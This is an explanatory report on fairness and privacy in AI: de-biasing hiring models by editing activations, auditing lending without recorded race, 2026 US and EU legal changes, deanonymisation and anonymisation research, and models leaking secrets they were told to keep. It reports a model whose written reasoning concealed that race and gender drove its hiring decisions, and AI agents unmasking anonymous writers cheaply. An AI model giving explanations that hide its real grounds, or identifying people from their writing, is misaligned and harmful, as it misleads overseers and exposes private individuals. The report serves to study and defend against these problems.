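If *v* stands for the internal numbers, *u* for the direction (scaled to length one) and *b* for the position of the midpoint, the third step replaces *v* with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The formula changes the numbers only along the direction *u*. The researchers did the same for gender.

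The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, even though the texts Karvonen and Marks had used to find the direction were about other decisions and didn't use colleges to signal race. So the models had probably connected the colleges with race. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the direction may also represent other things the models associate with race.

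The edit had small side effects in most cases. On a standard general-knowledge exam, three of the four edited models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and the fourth lost 3.7. In tests where the models had shown no bias before the edit, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Race may still have been recoverable from the edited representations, as sex was after similar edits to X-ray models. But the researchers were trying to change the models' decisions, which did not require erasing race completely.

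An employer can make such edits only with access to the model's internal numbers. Many companies rent a model over the internet and control only what they send to it.

Employers can't find the bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. To detect the bias, an employer would have to submit the same résumé twice, changing only the clue to the candidate's race or gender, as the researchers did.

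## Can unfair treatment be found if nobody records the attribute?

An employer can test a language model by submitting the same résumé twice with one clue to race or sex changed, but this doesn't show how the model treated the people who actually applied. An auditor has to know, or at least estimate, which group each applicant belonged to. A company that never records race or sex therefore can't easily check whether leaving them out of its model prevented unfair treatment.

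### Collecting, testing and deciding

A company can collect a sensitive attribute and use it only to test a model, not to make decisions about people. To compare approval rates, an auditor needs each applicant's group and the decision. To check calibration or error rates, the auditor also needs the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid.

US law on small-business lending tries to keep the data used to test for unfair treatment away from the people making loan decisions. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to ask small firms about the race, ethnicity and sex of their main owners and, where feasible, to hide the answers from the staff who decide on the loan. Under the CFPB's current version of the rule, lenders must comply from January 1, 2028. Collecting the data still carries some risk, because hackers can steal them and later managers can use them for something else.

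### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US auditors who lack records of race usually estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG, which Elliott and colleagues (2009) described in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List*. The lending audit discussed earlier relied on estimates from surnames and addresses too. The method has three steps:

1. Look up the surname in a census table, which gives the share of people with that name who belong to each racial group.
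2. Look up what fraction of each group's national population lives in the applicant's neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100 percent.

In symbols, for race *r*, surname *n* and neighbourhood *g*:

P(r | n, g) = P(r | n) · P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ P(r′ | n) · P(g | r′)

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are White. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 100,000 White people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White. The applicant's chance of being Black is therefore 1.2 out of the total of 1.8, or 67 percent. The address raises the estimate above 40 percent because Black people make up a larger share of the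 neighbourhood than of the country. This is true even if most of the neighbourhood's residents are White, as they would be if White people outnumbered Black people five to one nationally.

The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. It also works better for some groups than others. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so for them the estimate depends heavily on the address.

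Regulators have based large cases on such estimates. In 2013 the CFPB and the US Department of Justice alleged that Ally, a car lender, had charged minority borrowers more, and Ally agreed to pay $98 million. Lenders still resent these cases. When the CFPB asked for comments on its new credit rule, an industry commenter cited the agency's allegations against car lenders as an abuse of disparate-impact law.

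### Why a cut-off exaggerates gaps

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why auditors tend to exaggerate gaps between groups when they turn probabilities into labels, for example by counting everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of being Black as Black and dropping the uncertain cases.

Take three invented neighbourhoods with 1,000 loan applicants each. The auditor knows only where people live.

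| | Share in group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 90% | 50% |
| Second neighbourhood | 50% | 70% |
| Third neighbourhood | 10% | 90% |

If the lender treats neighbours alike, it approves 81 percent of group A and 59 percent of group B, a gap of 21 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. An auditor with an 80 percent cut-off labels everyone in the first neighbourhood as B and everyone in the third as A, drops the second, and reports a gap of 40 points. Dropping the mixed second neighbourhood, where both groups did equally well, would by itself raise the gap to 32 points. The rest of the increase comes from wrong labels, since the auditor counts A applicants in the poorly served first neighbourhood as B and B applicants in the well-served third neighbourhood as A.

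Random mistakes have the opposite effect and make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Suppose an auditor guesses sex from first names, and one in ten people given each label is mislabelled. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decision, the measured gap is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1, or 80 percent, of the true gap, and the auditor can divide by 0.8 to correct it. BISG's mistakes are not random, because they depend on where people live, and so do incomes and loan decisions.

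Chen and colleagues propose counting people fractionally, so that each applicant in the first neighbourhood counts as 0.9 of a person in group B and 0.1 of a person in group A. In the example, this gives the true gap exactly. But suppose the lender approves group B 10 points less often than group A within every neighbourhood, while each neighbourhood's overall approval rate stays the same. The true gap is then 27 points, but the fractional method still gives 21. It misses the part of the gap between people with the same probability of belonging to group B, which is where open discrimination by a lender would appear.

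Chen and colleagues tested both methods on public records of US mortgage applications, using location as the only clue to race. Cut-offs generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off chosen. The fractional method tended to understate the gap.

### What the data can and cannot settle

An auditor can also calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou) shows how to do this and proves that census data linked through proxies generally can't identify the exact gap. In the example, the lender approved 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the second neighbourhood, and between 200 and 500 of those approved could belong to group B. Adding up the extremes for all three neighbourhoods, the lender could have favoured group A by up to 60 points or group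 B by up to 7. Better proxies would narrow the range, but they would also make it easier for a lender to discriminate.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues got a much narrower range in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The US tax authority does not record taxpayers' race and selects returns for audit without it. The researchers combined the fractional estimate with a second one, which fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black and compares the line's values at 0 and 100 percent. In the loan example, this gives a gap of 50 points. The true gap lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers are audited more than other taxpayers with the same probability of being Black, and if audit rates also rise with that probability within each of the two groups. The researchers checked these conditions on taxpayers whose race appeared in voter records.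 They concluded that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, which is a large disparity even at the low end.

*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) found that a more accurate guess about individuals doesn't always give a better estimate of the gap, because the estimate depends on how the errors fall across groups and outcomes. A small sample with recorded race, like the voter records, may therefore be more useful than a more accurate way of guessing it.

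### Keeping the attribute from the decision-maker

Voluntary surveys are a cheap way to collect the attribute solely for testing, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 women who apply for a loan, then surveys all 1,000. If half of the approved women reply but only a quarter of the refused women do, the approval rate among those who reply will be 75 percent, compared with the true rate of 60 percent. The lender can reduce this problem by surveying applicants before it decides.

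A company can also let an outsider hold the data. Since 2020 the rental company Airbnb has had a contractor judge what race a stranger would assume US users are, based on their first names and photos. The contractor doesn't see the rest of the account, and Airbnb removes identifying details before analysing bookings. It reported that in 2021 guests who appeared White succeeded in 94.1 percent of their booking attempts and guests who appeared Black in 91.4 percent. Apparent race suits this purpose because hosts react to what they see. It would work less well for checking a credit model, which isn't given photos.

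With encrypted computation, people don't have to trust any single outsider with their answers. Suppose three people answer 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means they belong to a group. Each person's device picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 37, 82 and 5, and sends it to one server. The device then subtracts that number from the answer, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the result (64, 18 and 96) to a second server. The numbers on either server alone reveal nothing about the answers. But the first server's total is 124 and the second's is 178, which add up to 302, and the last two digits, 02, give the correct count of 2.

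*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) used more elaborate versions of this technique to train models and check their fairness without anyone seeing the attributes. In 2022 Meta announced that a polling company would ask US Instagram users about their race and split the encrypted answers among several outside institutions. Meta would receive only totals. The protection fails if the institutions pool their data, and a total for a very small group can reveal its members' answers. Encryption also can't correct false answers or a low response rate.

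### What US lenders may collect

Mortgage lenders in the United States must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. If an applicant refuses to answer, a lender that meets them in person must record its own impression. For credit cards, car loans and most personal loans, lenders generally may not ask, except for a self-test in which they tell applicants that answering is optional. The CFPB left these limits in place when it overhauled Regulation B in 2026, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes, so auditors of these loans mostly still have to estimate race.

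The legal importance of the answer has changed. Regulation B, which applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB issued a rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, stating that the act contains no such test. Neutral inputs remain unlawful if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute.

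Suppose a lender doesn't give its model applicants' sex, but the model still charges women more than their risk justifies, as the online lending platform's apparently did. Under the old rule, a woman could have argued that the lender should have used a less discriminatory alternative, but under the new one she has no claim unless the lender meant to treat women differently. The word "advantaging" also seems to rule out guessing applicants' sex to correct the prices, which was the remedy that worked best in Kelley and colleagues' simulation.

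Leaving the attribute out therefore matters much more legally than before. A lender can defend itself by showing that its model never received race or sex and that the lender chose the other inputs to predict repayment. Whether the model works equally well for everyone matters only as evidence of intent. One industry commenter accepted that unequal results could help prove intent, while others asked the CFPB to say that statistical gaps alone are not enough. Lenders also have less reason to look for gaps, because they have no federal duty to fix them.

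Some lenders still want to check for unfair treatment, partly because outcomes matter under other laws. They asked the CFPB to confirm that they may estimate applicants' race for this purpose. In *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the law firm Husch Blackwell interprets the final rule as a signal that they may.

### The argument over the 2026 rule

The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the credit act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. In employment and housing law, the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims largely because the statutes mention effects, with phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable". The credit act has no such phrase. The agency says regulators had found the effects test only in congressional reports. It also worries that the test leads lenders to consider race when designing policies and discourages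 them from trying cheaper or newer methods.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Critics point out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in 1971, three years before Congress passed the credit law. The act also requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. One federal appeals court has held that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

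The critics' most useful precedent is a 2015 housing case, in which the Supreme Court allowed such claims under a section on home loans that doesn't mention effects. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on an older case about a law that mentioned effects in a neighbouring clause. No clause in the credit law mentions effects, so the precedent helps the critics but doesn't settle the matter.

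Their practical objection is stronger. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that a law against intentional discrimination is inadequate for AI, because few developers set out to discriminate and companies often keep their data and designs secret. The online lending platform's prices for women support this. The CFPB has a point that a lender can't narrow a racial gap without looking at race at some stage, but a lender can compare two models' results by race and use the better one without giving any applicant's race to the model. Commenters also complained that the agency gave no examples of lenders misusing protected attributes to avoid liability.

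The rule's reach is limited. According to NCLC, the housing law still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and several states, including New York, Massachusetts and California, have strong credit discrimination laws. The New York State Department of Financial Services has reminded lenders that unequal results may be unlawful in the state. At the federal level, however, the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, though it can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

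Courts will decide whether the CFPB has read the act correctly. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the agency failed to answer serious objections. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC, a consumer group, represents those plaintiffs, so its analysis of the rule is not neutral. By early December 2026, neither court appeared to have decided whether the rule is valid.

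### Testing for bias under EU law

European data protection law sets special limits on data about ethnic origin and health, but not on data about sex or age. An insurer therefore doesn't need an exception to check whether its prices still depend on sex despite the 2011 ruling, but a lender needs one to test for ethnic bias.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, originally offered an exception only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Providers are the companies that develop a system or have it developed, and deployers are the companies that use one. In July 2026 the Union amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the exception to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. The broader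 exception has applied since the amendments took effect on July 27.

The European Parliament and Council explain the extension in the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They call detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, and note that deployers can also introduce bias and that lower-risk systems can do harm. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and wrongly keeps some groups from getting them.

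Article 4a allows sensitive data to be used only to detect and correct bias, and only where "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed allowing such bias testing for all AI systems. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for strict necessity and a clearly limited scope, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers restored the strict-necessity requirement in May, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. For systems that are not high-risk, and for deployers, the possible bias must also threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

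Under the remaining conditions, the company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record why. It must protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonyms and strict limits on access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects people's privacy, but a company that retrains its model a year later may have to collect the data again to repeat the audit.

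Article 4a also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. A literal reading makes it hard for a company to give its records to an outside auditor, even one that would keep them from the company's decision-makers. Encrypted computation might satisfy the condition, because no outsider can read the answers, but the article doesn't specify whether sending out encrypted fragments counts as a transfer.

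The AI Act does not yet require most of this testing. The duty to look for bias applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 4a creates no duty for anyone else. The Omnibus postponed the providers' duty to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The exception is available earlier so that providers can prepare.

A European lender can't avoid these rules by guessing ethnicity from names and addresses. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that data counts as sensitive if someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it, and the same reasoning seems to cover an estimate of ethnic origin. Such estimates would also often be poor, because many European countries, including France, have no census data on race to base them on.

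## Does removing personal details from text protect privacy?

Removing names, numbers and addresses from a text keeps those details from whoever receives it, but often doesn't stop a language model from identifying the writer or inferring facts that the text doesn't state. A model can often guess traits such as ethnicity from a few paragraphs of ordinary writing.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to improve a letter about a dispute with her hospital. The company that runs the chatbot may store the letter, train a future model on it or lose it to hackers. The model may infer her age or an illness, although she mentioned neither (attribute inference). If she later posts the letter on a forum under a made-up name, a reader may use a model to find out who she is (re-identification). The company can't keep or leak her name if it never receives it, but attribute inference and re-identification remain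 possible unless she also removes other details that reveal her traits or identity.

Software can also replace personal details with invented ones before a message leaves the user's computer. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial in which a Claude model was told to recover the original details from 100 such messages and recovered none. That is good evidence that the replaced details stay hidden, but the trial didn't measure what the model could guess from the rest of the message.

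A user who asks an online model to remove personal details from a text has already given those details to a company. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) trained models small enough to run on a user's own computer. On invented profiles and comments, the models balanced privacy against readability about as well as a tool built on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model of 2023.

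### What a model can infer from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration that personal attributes can be inferred from everyday writing. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, labeled them for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status, and gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent).

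Many of the clues were details few people would think to hide. In one example, someone complained about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the person lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. A human investigator could have done the same, but Staab and colleagues estimate that the models were 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster.

The 85.5 percent figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader when there was something to find. It does not show how much GPT-4 could learn about a random Reddit user, because the researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal personal facts and scored only the attributes they could label with fair confidence. They also had no way to confirm their labels with the users.

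They then ran the comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft that replaced places, names, dates, ages and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86 to 55 percent, even though the tool was supposed to remove every place name. The tool worked best where a comment directly revealed the attribute. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the attributes the researchers had rated easiest to infer, but only from 69 to 62 percent on the few they had rated hardest.

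### From a text to a name

A few inferred facts can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a town has 40,000 adults, half of them women. If one in 60 of the women is 47 years old, one in 40 of those is a nurse, and one in eight of those nurses is divorced, only about one woman in the town is a divorced 47-year-old nurse. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out between 63 and 87 percent of the United States population.

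Until recently, linking an anonymous account to a person this way took either structured data or hours of skilled work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models had changed that. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent), and 90 percent of the identifications it made were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

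In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Even when they set the confidence cutoff high enough that 99 percent of accepted matches were right, they found 45 percent of the accounts. An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1 percent.

The researchers acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most. Someone who links a forum account to their real name has little reason to be careful about what they post, and everyone in the matching test had an account to find. A smaller experiment tested real redactions, in interviews with 125 scientists that the AI company Anthropic had conducted and published. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and can't be certain.

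Posting less offers some protection. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match Reddit users' comments in a large film forum with the same users' comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3 percent of the users who mentioned a single film in both places and 48 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

By November 2026 an attacker sometimes no longer needed the web search. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that publicly available models can name the author of a single text without tools, a list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing. This presumably works best for people who have published a lot, but with more reasoning the models also identified authors they had little information about. An anonymous peer review could therefore reveal its author even if it contains no personal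 details. Even the two models that refused the task most often did so for fewer than 2 percent of documents. Paraphrasing the text gave only partial protection.

### Why deleting names and numbers is not enough

Most redaction software looks for particular kinds of words, such as names, places and phone numbers. Its makers usually report how many of these it finds, but finding most of them may not protect anyone. If someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, a reader can still work out their age after either number is deleted.

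Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, therefore measured how many people an attacker could still identify after redaction. They had a model write medical consultations, meetings and chatbot conversations about invented people whose characteristics came from US census records. The texts contained details such as occupation and date of birth, and most also contained a direct identifier, such as a phone number or email address. After each tool redacted the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the missing details. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or if fewer than five people in the US matched its correct guesses.

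| Share of people re-identified | Details stated plainly | Details stated in an unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |

Personal details can appear in unusual forms, such as slang or a phone number with odd punctuation. Azure's tool left the fewest people exposed, partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text, while GPT-4.1 cut more precisely. When a text only implied the details, the average tool made almost no difference. Krčo and colleagues chose people with rare combinations of characteristics, so the percentages describe those who most need protection and would be lower for the average person.

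A tool that works in one country can also fail in another. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers. When the texts stated the details, a language model given either of two redaction prompts left 23 to 29 percent of people identifiable. In texts written in Bahasa Malaysia, the widely used tool Presidio left 40 percent identifiable even though it kept little of the original wording.

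A document can also protect its main subject and expose everyone else in it. Oh and colleagues examined 675 court judgments and online posts, most of which mention several people, and counted the facts an attacker could still infer about each person. If *Oᵢ* is the number of facts about person *i* in the original and *Aᵢ* is the number still inferable after redaction, the average protection of the *N* people in the document is

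(1/N) · Σᵢ (1 − Aᵢ/Oᵢ)

Suppose a court judgment contains eight facts about the applicant and two about a witness, and after redaction an attacker can still infer two facts about each. Protection is 60 percent when all ten facts are counted together, but only 37.5 percent when averaged across the two people, because the applicant's protection is 75 percent and the witness's is zero. Oh and colleagues found cases in which software had masked over 90 percent of the identifying passages, yet protection measured by inference was as low as 33 percent. Methods designed to protect one main person left the other people in the text substantially more exposed.

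### Rewriting a text until a model can't guess

If a model can find the clues, it can also help remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, proposed a method called *adversarial anonymisation*, which pits two models against each other:

1. One model reads the text, guesses the writer's age, location and other attributes, and explains which clues it used.
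2. The other model rewrites the passages that contained those clues, changing as little else as possible.
3. The first model tries again on the new version, and the process repeats until it can no longer guess or reaches a set number of rounds.

On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 could infer 86.7 percent of the personal attributes from the original comments, 66.3 percent after Microsoft's tool had masked personal details in them, and 41.6 percent after five rounds of rewriting. When the rewriting model worked without the explanations, five rounds protected people less than two rounds with them.

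Fifty volunteers rated samples of the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for the masked ones. The score for meaning fell with each extra round, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three. The method was best at hiding precise facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 still identified the right country 46 percent of the time, but the right city only 1 percent of the time.

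A newer method tries to preserve what the writer means to say. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model identifies the purpose of a post before removing anything. For example, a man asking for advice about his divorce has to mention the divorce, but probably not his home town. The table compares this method with older ones on two collections of Reddit-style posts, PersonalReddit and SynthPAI. The scores for meaning run from 0 to 1.

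| | Correct guesses, PersonalReddit | Meaning kept, PersonalReddit | Correct guesses, SynthPAI | Meaning kept, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% | 1.00 | 61% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing only | 61% | 0.94 | 58% | 0.85 |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 41% | 0.79 | 50% | 0.73 |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 37% | 0.83 | 33% | 0.85 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 35% | 0.96 | 41% | 0.98 |

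On PersonalReddit, the new method hid slightly more personal information than adversarial anonymisation and kept much more of the text's meaning. On SynthPAI, it also kept more of the meaning but protected privacy less.

The averages hide large differences between attributes. On PersonalReddit, Shen and colleagues' method cut correct guesses about location from 59 to 10 percent, but a model could still guess the writer's sex 73 percent of the time, and its guesses about income didn't get worse. Some correct guesses are unavoidable. If 70 percent of a forum's users were men, an attacker who always guessed "man" would be right 70 percent of the time, whatever anyone deleted. Staab and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes guessed correctly by relying on a stereotype, for example when a post was about lipstick. A fairer test of redaction would compare the attacker's guesses with those it could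 make without reading the text.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that rewriting a post can't fully protect its writer's personal attributes, because a model can always guess an attribute with only a few possible values. They add a string of words to the end of the post, chosen to make a model refuse to guess. Combined with rewriting, this cut the accuracy of several openly available models from about 50 percent to below 5 percent. But an attacker who deletes the added words can still use the clues that survive the rewriting.

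Adversarial anonymisation also depends on being told what to hide. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the full list of 15 kinds of detail in their texts, it left 2 percent of people identifiable from plainly stated details and 18 percent from unusually written ones. When they gave it five of the 15, the figures rose to 44 and 64 percent. Real attackers may also be stronger than those in these tests. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of such defences used only attackers that couldn't search the web.

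### Can people tell what gives them away?

People who write to a chatbot usually have to decide what to leave out. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 US adults to judge short invented posts, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes. The participants recognised the inferable attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location (67 percent) and worst on occupation (21 percent). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

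Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the post to hide it. Only 28 percent of their rewrites worked, compared with 50 percent of those by ChatGPT, which was given the same information and a simple prompt. One post said that people had respected the writer more for "driving them around", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people "rides", which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the reference to driving.

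Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Generalising a detail, deleting it or making it ambiguous worked more often. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 37 percent of paraphrases succeeded, compared with 63 percent of deletions and 67 percent of generalisations. These figures are useful mainly for comparing strategies, because the researchers tried to include equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The participants also had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew which fact to hide.

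### Telling a model to keep a secret

A user or company could instead give a model the sensitive fact and tell the model not to mention it. This lets the model take the fact into account, but it is less secure than leaving the fact out.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. The word never appeared in a story, but it often influenced what the model wrote. One model whose word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument with a warm amber glow. A second copy of each model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. It beat the 50 percent expected from random guessing for five of the seven models, and was right 79 percent of the time for Llama 4.

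Choosing between two stories is much easier than naming the secret word. But with up to 20 guesses and no list of options, the reader still named the exact word for 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6.

Holtzman and West also tried a stricter instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. Most models then wrote conspicuously about something else. One model, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over 90 miles an hour. The reader matched Opus's stories correctly only 25 percent of the time, so anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 75 percent of the time. The stricter instruction did reduce how often the reader could name the exact word, from 45 of 210 stories to 2 across all seven models.

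How much a model leaks depends on how much freedom it has in what it writes. Short jokes revealed nothing, mainly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays by most models and stories by the smallest models also revealed nothing. A routine business letter may therefore be safer than a story, but nobody should rely on this to protect a medical diagnosis. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft a letter to a patient's employer should leave the diagnosis out of the prompt if the letter doesn't depend on it. The model then can't leak the diagnosis unless it guesses it from other details in the prompt.

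### Data minimisation and inferred facts in EU law

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a rule called *data minimisation*. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) applies this idea to chatbots by searching for the version of a prompt that discloses the least but still gets a useful answer. For example, someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has to name both, but doesn't have to say who is taking them.

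The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which gives companies a reason to redact. But deleting names is usually not enough to make data anonymous. As Krčo and colleagues explain, the legal test is whether someone could identify the person, directly or indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use. If others could still do so with extra information, the data are only *pseudonymous* and the law still applies. When identification took an expert many hours, a company could argue that nobody was likely to attempt it. That argument is much weaker when an AI agent can try for a few dollars. Under British guidance, organisations should now consider language models when they assess the risk of identification.

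Inferred facts can also trigger the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. In the Lithuanian case mentioned earlier, the revealing detail was a partner's name in an official's declaration of interests. In 2024 the Court of Justice treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even if the medicine needed no prescription and might be for someone else. The rules therefore apply to a company that uses a chatbot to work out which users are depressed, even if it never asks them.

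The law is less clear when a company stores ordinary conversations from which a model could infer an illness, but nobody tries to. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said the rules on sensitive data don't depend on whether the company set out to obtain the information. Taken literally, this could make almost any long chat history sensitive, since a capable model could infer something about the writer's health or beliefs from most such histories.

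### When a service has to guess a user's age

Sometimes a service infers a fact to protect the user. A chatbot can't treat children more carefully unless it can identify them, and a child can easily type a false date of birth. In January 2026 OpenAI began using *age prediction* in ChatGPT, which estimates from a person's account and behaviour whether they are under 18. If the system classifies someone as under 18, it limits sensitive content. Adults misclassified this way can remove the limits by proving their age.

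An age-detection system has two error rates that matter, the share of children it treats as adults and the share of adults it treats as children. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10,000 users are under 18, and its system recognises 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the adults. It then restricts 900 children and 450 adults and misses 100 children. If the service set the system to flag users more readily, it might recognise 95 percent of the children but flag 15 percent of the adults. It would then miss only 50 children, but it would restrict more adults (1,350) than children (950).

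The research on attribute inference doesn't provide real values for these rates. GPT-4's estimate of a Reddit user's age matched that of Staab and colleagues 78 percent of the time, but the task didn't involve separating children from adults. A service that tracks when and how people use their accounts also has different evidence from someone who reads only their posts.

Age prediction also conflicts with data minimisation. To protect children, the service has to analyse the behaviour of all its users, and adults it mistakes for children may have to submit a selfie or an identity document, which reveals far more than a date of birth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but this duty doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. A service that checks ages can reduce the intrusion by recording only whether the user is an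 adult and deleting the evidence.

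## Does keeping hazardous material out of training data make a model safer?

Removing hazardous texts from a language model's training data can leave the model with little of the technical knowledge in those texts. That knowledge is usually harder to restore than knowledge a developer has tried to suppress after training. But a filtered model can still use the information if someone supplies it, and filtering out offensive language can make a model harder to control. Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones people use every day.

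### Filtering compared with refusal

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it practises predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Data filtering changes that collection, usually in five steps:

1. The developer decides what to exclude, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and gathers examples of hazardous and harmless documents.
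2. A smaller model, the *classifier*, learns from these examples to score documents for hazard.
3. The developer removes the documents that score above a cut-off and usually adds others, so that the amount of training stays the same.
4. The developer trains a model from scratch on the new collection.
5. Researchers give hazardous and ordinary test questions to this model and to one trained on the unfiltered collection.

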